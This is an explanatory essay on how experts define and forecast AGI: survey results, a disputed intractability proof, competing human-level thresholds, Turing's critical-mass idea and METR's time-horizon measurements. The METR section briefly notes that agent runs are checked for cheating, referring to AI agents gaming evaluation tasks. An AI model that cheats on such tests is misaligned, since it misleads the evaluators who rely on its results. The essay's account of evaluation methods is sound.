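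*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate survey, in which AI experts rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and the average rating was 2.54, a little below the midpoint. Yann LeCun took a similar but narrower view, telling Fortune that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude).

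These arguments do not imply that AGI is far away. A researcher could think that current methods will fail and still expect someone to invent better ones by 2035. The 76% figure is about one route to AGI and includes no date, so it does not contradict the mid-century forecast.

Many respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that neural networks would be enough without symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit statements and applies logical rules to them. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at a human level. Among those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. The chapter on embodied AI argues that text leaves out much of the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers have, and that a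 machine can get this common sense only by interacting with the world. But it concedes that embodiment is "not strictly necessary" for learning how causes and effects work.

Rossi's doubts were about reasoning. She told Brodsky that some models could solve mathematics problems at the level of an Olympiad gold medallist but still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She expected progress to come from combining different kinds of system, for example by having a language model propose an answer and a symbolic program check whether it makes sense.

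The survey appeared in March 2025, and mathematics has since become one of the areas where AI has advanced most. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This is strong evidence against the view that the arithmetic mistakes showed neural networks could not reason. It is weaker evidence against the view of the 76%, because developers also trained their enlarged models to work through problems at length, let them use other software and had many copies work together. In some of the most striking cases, a computer program checked every line of the proof, which is close to the combination Rossi described. A defender of scaling could reply that the program only checks the proof and that all the ideas come from a neural network.

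Whether the majority was right depends partly on what respondents took "current AI approaches" to mean. The AAAI report already mentioned "large reasoning models", and evidence since then counts more strongly against the view of respondents who included those models than against the view of those who had in mind only a bigger version of the 2023 chatbots. Respondents may also have been out of date. Henry Kautz, who led the panel's work on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag "about a year or two behind the technology".

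The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a more general reason not to project from recent successes. Mitchell's essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. Mitchell describes the first, Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy, as the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The essay also warns against assuming that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. A chess grandmaster impresses us more than a toddler who walks across a cluttered room, but engineers built a champion chess program long before they built a robot that could cross the room reliably.

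A third fallacy is to take names literally. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a program that does well on it seems to comprehend what it reads, even if it has only learned which words tend to appear in the right answers. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Many respondents to AAAI's questions on embodiment would also reject this belief.

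Mitchell's first point applies most clearly to systems like Deep Blue, whose methods were of little use outside games. It applies less well to a model that improves at law, programming and translation from the same training, because that model is already broad and the question is how much broader it can get. But the other three points still matter. People are very impressed when a system proves a hard theorem, but this may indicate less than it seems to about how the system would cope with an ordinary week in an office.

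### An attempted proof that AGI is out of reach

Some critics think that no amount of progress of this kind will be enough. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that machine learning cannot produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that AGI is therefore possible in principle, but they think people have wrongly inferred from this that it is possible in practice.

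Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a machine to behave like a human. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks a suitable behaviour more often than chance:

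Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- A is the program that the learning method produces, and A(s) is what it does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, it is 1%.
- n is the length of the description of a situation, in bits.
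- ε(n) is the margin over chance. It may get smaller as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

The method does not have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 over a power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy on purpose. They reason that if even this version is infeasible, the real task must be even less feasible.

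"Infeasible" here means intractable, which is to say that no method can do the job in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. A fixed power such as n³ grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. If n is 100, n³ is a million, but 2ⁿ is about 10^30, and a computer performing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to carry out that many.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees sample strings of n zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that the puzzle is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Like other results of this type, this one relies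 on the widely accepted assumption that no fast method exists for a large class of problems known as NP-hard.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give the method samples from the puzzle. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour".
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one.
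4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly have found one that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, it cannot have done so.
5. The best program's score therefore solves the puzzle, and does so quickly.
6. But no fast method can solve the puzzle, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.

van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from this. They call any AI system built in the near future a "decoy" that cannot approximate human behaviour, however impressive it seems. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could quickly build the pieces and join them together, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

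In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap at step 2. The proof gives D two meanings. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the formal argument, it can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the strings in the puzzle. A method that learns from human behaviour may fail completely on those strings, in which case it does not solve the puzzle and no contradiction follows.

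The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such distribution. But then it shows only that no method can quickly learn everything that a fast program can do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic problem hard because problems of its type are hard in general, even though some have a structure that makes them easy.

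To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to photographs. The mathematics is the same if "the label of this photograph" replaces "what a human would do", so the proof would also show that machines cannot learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used to train and test image-recognition programs. Machines learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

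Real learners succeed because the world has structure and they have suitable inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small shapes in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that no learner's biases could suit it.

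One could try to repair the argument by finding some human behaviour that is as patternless as the puzzle. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand, and nobody can learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy answers that this failure is not interesting, because the data leave out the key. Long calculations on paper are another candidate, but they may be much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps.

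Guerzhoy's objection to the proof succeeds, but it does not show that machines can learn to match humans. He says that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases. Children show that a learner that starts with the right structure can learn human-like behaviour from a modest amount of experience. Evolution supplied that structure, and nobody has proved how hard it would be for engineers to find an equivalent.

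The proof is also limited as an argument about AGI because it concerns imitation. Ingenia fails unless the machine acts as a human might, whereas an AGI only has to do the work. A program that proves a theorem in a way no mathematician would think of has still proved it. Developers increasingly train systems on problems with checkable answers, such as writing software that runs correctly, and reward any solution that works.

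van Rooij and colleagues are on firmer ground when they attack the idea that AGI is inevitable. Anyone who says that it must arrive soon because it is possible in principle has left out a step, as the argument from aim to result also did. But they ask for too much when they say that such a person needs a method that provably succeeds. Nobody had a proof that neural networks would learn to recognise photographs, and it was still reasonable to expect it once early versions kept improving. They also make their own view hard to test, since they tell anyone who finds an AI system very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough".

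### Human intelligence as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, however much time and computing power engineers have. They say that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of such a system.

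The second step relies on Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a complex system as one that keeps changing and whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. The solar system has many parts but isn't complex in this sense, because the parts and the laws governing them stay the same, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. They think machine learning fails on complex systems too, because it needs past examples that resemble future cases. Conversation is one of their main examples. Two people can change the subject, make a joke about something said an hour earlier or start using a word in a new way, and no collection of past conversations covers everything they might do next.

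They are probably right that nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular person will say next year, but AGI does not require this. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a given day next year either, yet their models can produce realistic weather. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation likewise requires only a system that behaves roughly as a brain does, not one that matches a particular brain thought for thought. An AGI would not even have to resemble a brain, just as Deep Blue did not need a model of the world champion's nervous system to beat him at chess.

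Guerzhoy points out that whether a machine can learn to predict some part of the world from past examples depends on what the world is like, so anyone who says it cannot needs evidence about the world as well as mathematics. For conversation, the evidence has gone against Landgrebe and Smith. Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and chatbots can now discuss almost any subject, follow a change of topic and pick up a newly invented word. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that this is not real mastery of language, but that would be a claim about understanding, and a machine could do the work of an AGI without understanding.

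The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI agrees with them that intelligence depends on a changing relationship between an agent and its surroundings, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, and that the main challenge is "coping with the realities of the world". But it reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building one.

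## Where the human threshold is set

The human threshold is the level of human performance a machine must reach to count as AGI, and people disagree widely about where to set it. One forecaster may mean a machine that does most office work as well as a typical employee, while another means a machine that beats the best specialist at everything. They could agree about how fast AI is improving and still give dates decades apart.

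### Which humans, which tasks

"Human level" could refer to typical adults, to experts or to the best person alive. A typical adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a contract, and hardly anyone can do both. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on how to add up their abilities. This is a fair objection to a mathematical definition, but a forecaster only needs to name a group of people and use it consistently.

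The choice of tasks matters as much. If a machine has to do every task, a single weakness, such as being unable to fold laundry, could keep it below the threshold for years. Counting only non-physical tasks excludes folding laundry, and counting only paid work excludes most of what people do for their friends and children. A definition also has to specify whether the machine may cost more than the human and whether a single failure disqualifies it.

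Four well-known definitions make these choices differently:

- OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which a machine passes if it could completely automate economically important jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopted it as a working definition.
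- Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank machines by the percentile of skilled adults they match.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score machines on ten mental abilities and require full marks.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Cost limit | Does one failure disqualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
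| OpenAI | "Humans", with no further detail | Most economically valuable work | None | No |
| Nilsson | The people who normally do each job | Economically important jobs, including physical ones | None | Depends on the list of jobs |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | None | Probably not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Tests of ten mental abilities | None | Yes |

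"Most" in OpenAI's 2018 definition could refer to most occupations or to most of the work people do. If a machine outperforms people in six of an economy's ten occupations, but those six employ only a third of all workers, it meets the definition in the first sense but not the second. OpenAI may now care less about this definition. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles published that year by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI and more on present concerns.

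Nilsson first required machines to perform human jobs, then only to be capable of performing them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. Morris and colleagues give another reason to look at capability. A machine may be able to do a job that law or public opinion reserves for people, and its legal position is irrelevant to its intelligence.

The employment test also leaves unclear whether "human level" means the level of one human or of humanity. MIRI suggested listing important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, including the driving test for truckers, but doubted that any single person could pass the exams for a long list. A machine that passed them all would match a whole workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject that standard and want to measure what well-educated individuals can often do, not the combined knowledge of all such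 people.

None of the four definitions includes cost, but HLMI and FAOL, the events the large surveys ask about, both require machines to be cheaper than workers. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks better and more affordably than people, including physical tasks. The survey dates are closer to forecasts of Replacement AI than of what they call AGI.

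### How the percentile levels work

Morris and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the single finishing line with a series of levels. They rate a machine separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. There are five levels of performance above "no AI":

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better.
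- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than every human.

At each level, a machine is either narrow or general. Deep Blue, for example, was Exceptional but narrow. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. It needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it does not need a body or consciousness.

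The phrase "skilled adults" makes the levels more demanding than they look. On a test of written English, for instance, the comparison group contains only adults who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in a hundred can do a task, the median person with that skill is better at it than 99.5% of all adults. "Competent" therefore means roughly as good as an average professional in specialised work, and roughly as good as an average adult only in tasks that nearly everyone can do.

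Morris and colleagues match Shane Legg's definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, to their Competent level (the 50th percentile). They match OpenAI's definition to their Exceptional level (the 99th percentile). Two people who both say "AGI" may therefore have thresholds this far apart in mind.

The scheme is much less exact about generality. The definition of each level refers to "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues expect a future test to require "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual humans are also inconsistent. They also write that finding tasks which people can typically do and the machine cannot is enough to show that it has not reached a level. A machine that passed 70% of a representative set of tasks could meet the first of these standards but would fail the other two. Morris and colleagues leave the exact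 share and the list of tasks to later research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme has five levels of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality as well.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to make the missing measurements. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. An evaluator would give the machine unpublished tests of each faculty, give the same tests under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. The paper treats a machine below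 the median on even one faculty as having a significant weakness, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten as able to match almost anyone in the sample.

This threshold differs from "skilled adults" because the sample would include very few surgeons or translators. A machine could outperform 99% of the sample at some specialised task and still be worse than the average specialist. The difference matters less for broad faculties that everyone uses, like attention, than it would for occupational skills.

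### How the ten-ability scheme works

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at a well-educated adult, whom the machine must equal or surpass in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built up from statistical patterns in a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points:

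- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, meaning the solving of unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information for immediate use
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed at simple mental tasks

Each ability's points are divided among smaller parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (working out a hidden rule from examples) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people know and believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to a rule that changes without warning 1. To test long-term memory storage, an evaluator might show the machine a film and ask about its plot a week later. The scheme describes the tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a machine with the best materials available and award the points.

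The total runs from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a machine that proves theorems no mathematician could prove gets the same mathematics score as one that is only very good at school and introductory university mathematics. Most graduates would score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a full score as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested.

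Critics have focused on the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a machine scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, and asks whether something that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a machine could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of ability scores.

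The objection applies only to scores below 100%, because a machine that needs every point can't make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. The scheme therefore has a strict threshold but a lenient measure of progress towards it. A reader who sees a score of 90% may wrongly conclude that the machine is nine-tenths of the way there, when the last ten points could be the hardest to gain.

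The two schemes also disagree about workarounds. A machine that cannot store new memories may manage by keeping a long record of earlier work in view, as a forgetful person keeps a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and do not want evaluators to mistake it for memory, since it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Morris and colleagues hold that what a machine can do should count, not how it does it, so a record that worked well enough would be acceptable. Burnell and colleagues would likewise test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

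The ten-ability scheme also leaves out autonomy, which OpenAI's definition requires, so a machine could get full marks and still need someone to tell it what to do next. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes this omission and adds that the scheme does not make clear whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when a person prompts it.

### One machine, four verdicts

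Suppose tests place a machine at the 99th, 95th, 80th, 30th and 20th percentiles of adults on five abilities. Whether it has reached human level depends on the rule for combining the five scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average above the typical human | 324 ÷ 5 = 64.8 | Pass |
| Most abilities above the typical human | 3 of 5 above the 50th percentile | Pass |
| Every ability above the typical human | 2 of 5 below the 50th percentile | Fail |
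| 90th percentile on nearly all abilities | 2 of 5 at or above the 90th percentile | Fail |

One expert forecasting panel uses a definition similar to the last rule. Even the first verdict depends on how the abilities are weighted. If the two weak abilities count three times as much as the others, the average falls from about the 65th percentile to the 47th and the machine fails. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this dependence is unavoidable, because for any formula that reduces many abilities to one number, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

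The rules also produce different dates for AGI. The machine already passes the first two. If it gains ten percentile points a year on each ability until it reaches the 99th percentile, it will reach the 50th percentile on every ability in three years, and the 90th percentile on four of the five in six years. Forecasters who agreed about all of this could truthfully say that AGI is here, three years away, or six years away, depending on which rule they used.

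A machine that meets the rule "every ability above the typical human" has done something most people cannot. If the five abilities were unrelated, only one person in 32 would be above the median on all of them, and with ten abilities only one in 1,024. The real shares are higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still fall short.

### A threshold in nature

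All of these thresholds are conventions, and people could have put them elsewhere. Some writers think there is also a natural threshold, past which ability becomes general or begins to extend itself.

In the 1950 paper that proposed the Turing test, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are below the critical size, and an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are above it and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could also exceed the critical size.

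The arithmetic of a chain reaction shows why there would be a threshold. If each idea leads on average to r more, a single idea produces 1 + r + r² + … ideas in total, counting itself. When r is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A mind's r could therefore rise from 0.4 to 0.8 without much visible change, whereas a rise from 0.99 to 1 would remove the limit on how many ideas could follow from one.

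Turing places this threshold above the ability of most humans, so a machine could match a typical adult and still fall short of it. A machine might also pass it while being poor at many human tasks, if it were good enough at AI research to keep improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which can do all AI research and development without human input, and allow that Recursive AI could come first.

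The physicist David Deutsch proposed a different natural threshold in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He noticed that some systems gain unlimited reach from a small change, and called this a jump to universality. An alphabet, for example, can spell words that nobody has invented yet, while a script with one sign per word needs a new sign for each new word. He thinks that human minds have made a similar jump and can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand, and that people differ only in such things as speed, memory and interest. On this view, a machine either can create new explanations or cannot, and adding skills one at a time will not give it that ability.

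Universality would not be enough for AGI as people usually define it. A machine that could learn anything but needed a thousand years to learn accounting would cross Deutsch's line but be useless to an employer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such line exists. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think it varies along too many dimensions for any single score to capture. In their view, every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some extent.

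Evidence for Turing's threshold would have to come from successive rounds of improvement. Researchers could let a machine improve its own design with a fixed amount of computing power, let the improved machine do the same, and check whether the gains shrink each round. One impressive round would prove little, since a process with r at 0.9 also starts well and then dies away. The computing power has to stay fixed because buying more chips could keep the gains going from outside the process, like adding neutrons to a reactor.

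A jump of Deutsch's kind should show up as many abilities arriving together, including in subjects nobody had trained the machine in, along with a sudden fall in the effort it needs to learn the next one. The main danger is that a test can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a task has ten steps and the machine gets credit only when all ten are right, a steady rise in its reliability on each step from 80% to 90% to 99% raises its success on the whole task from 11% to 35% to 90%. Someone who sees only the final scores might think the machine had suddenly acquired a new ability. Gradually accelerating progress would not be enough to show a jump either. Morris and colleagues expect that a machine that can learn new skills may reach the next level faster, and that could happen without any critical point.

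### How wide the human range is

The choice between a typical adult and the best human matters less if machines pass quickly from one to the other, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued they will. They place the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale that runs from a mouse to minds far beyond ours, and they think the distance looks large to us only because we are used to comparing people with one another.

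AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes and rejects an argument that AI developers can be expected to cross the whole range of human ability almost at once. According to this argument, human brains are nearly identical in design, so very little engineering separates the least able person from the most able. There would then be no period of years in which machines could do less demanding jobs but not more demanding ones.

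AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, checked this against tasks on which machines had already crossed the range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that a program from 1957 played at about the level of a human beginner, with a rating of roughly 800, and that no program had a higher rating than the best human until 2006, 49 years later. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 did not establish that it was better than the best human, because a player can win a match against a stronger opponent.

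Other games gave similar results. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that machines took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for the same progress in that game. In the video game StarCraft, machines took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

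Machines crossed the human range fastest in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that they took over 14 years to match an untrained person at labelling photographs, but only three more, from 2012 to 2015, to match a trained one. The untrained level was based on five people, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Progress was slower in medicine, even across only the top of the range. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, reports that programs for detecting this eye disease went from just below expert level to slightly above it in about ten years, although the two programs are dated twenty years apart, to 1996 and 2016.

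These cases are strong evidence that the human range can be wide on a single task, but weaker evidence about AGI. Most of them are games, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently. How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how hard people are trying. A few enthusiasts with slow computers wrote the early chess programs, and a company with a large budget might have made the same progress much sooner. In image recognition, AI crossed the range in three years with large neural networks, which the leading general systems also use, so this case may be a better guide to AGI than draughts.

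The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found the evidence from games "overall very convincing" but asked how to reconcile it with the similarity of human brains. One possible answer, from AI Impacts, is that people differ partly because everyone carries harmful mutations. Small faults could make one brain much less able than another of the same design, just as removing a random part from a car engine usually makes it run worse. This does not mean that the engine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Engineers building a mind do not start from a faulty human one, so the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about how fast they will progress.

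If human ability at a task varies widely, the choice of human threshold can move a forecast by decades. A 1950 prediction of "human-level chess" by 1960 would have been right if it meant beginners, but almost forty years too early if it meant champions.

### A human yardstick for uneven machines

The discussion so far has assumed that human performance is a sensible measure for machines. It works well enough for people because their abilities tend to go together, which, as Chalmers noted, need not be true of machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that tests designed for people take such shared features of human intelligence for granted, and he therefore expects them to mislead when given to machines. A high IQ score is good evidence of a person's other abilities but poor evidence of a machine's.

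Chilson and Schwitzgebel call machines' abilities "strange intelligence" because they combine superhuman skill with mistakes that hardly any human would make, sometimes within the same subject. They think critics are wrong to treat a ridiculous error as proof that a machine lacks general intelligence, since optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. They also think enthusiasts are wrong to infer from a brilliant result in one subject that the machine is good at others.

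Unevenness is also a practical problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes machines that are very good on average but hard to use, because people cannot tell in advance which tasks the machines will get wrong. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. An average percentile would be almost no help to the consultants in deciding which tasks to hand over.

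Comparing machines with humans is still useful for judging whether machines can take over existing jobs. Employers designed those jobs around what people can do, and a machine that is superb at nine parts of a job may be unable to replace the worker if it cannot do the tenth. But the comparison is a poor measure of how powerful a machine has become. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect machines to become just like us before they become superhuman may be caught off guard. If a machine has to match humans at everything to count as AGI, it qualifies only when its slowest ability catches up, and by then it may have been far better than any human at the others for years.

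## How present systems measure against human performance

How close today's AI systems come to the human threshold varies widely from test to test. The best systems of late 2026 usually match or beat skilled programmers on self-contained coding tasks, but they fall short of what one research institute expects of its staff.

### Scores on the ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on their ten-ability scheme, in which only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57%.

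| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 got no points for four of the abilities. GPT-5 scored on three of those but still got none for long-term memory storage. A straight line through the two models' total scores would reach 100% in early 2029, but the same method would leave memory storage at zero.

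This lack of long-term memory matters more at work than in most tests. After a year in a job, an employee knows which customers complain and why the last software update failed. A model that stores nothing has to work from notes, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not count as memory. Newer models would presumably score above GPT-5's 57%, but the famous conjectures they have proved would not raise their scores, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

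### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known measurement of more recent systems is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted a measure of ability in human terms, because it was unclear what scores on existing benchmarks meant in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

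1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person taking an hour and another taking four would make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
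3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and checks for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here P(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks, 67% of 4-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

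The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, though people often take it for the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many small jobs does not lengthen an agent's horizon, because METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

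The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

### How far to trust the numbers

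In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 because few of the old ones were still too hard for models. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The change raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. For comparison, November's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

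Even the larger suite was soon too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for older models.

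The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon measured at 27 hours would really be 12 or 62.

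ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

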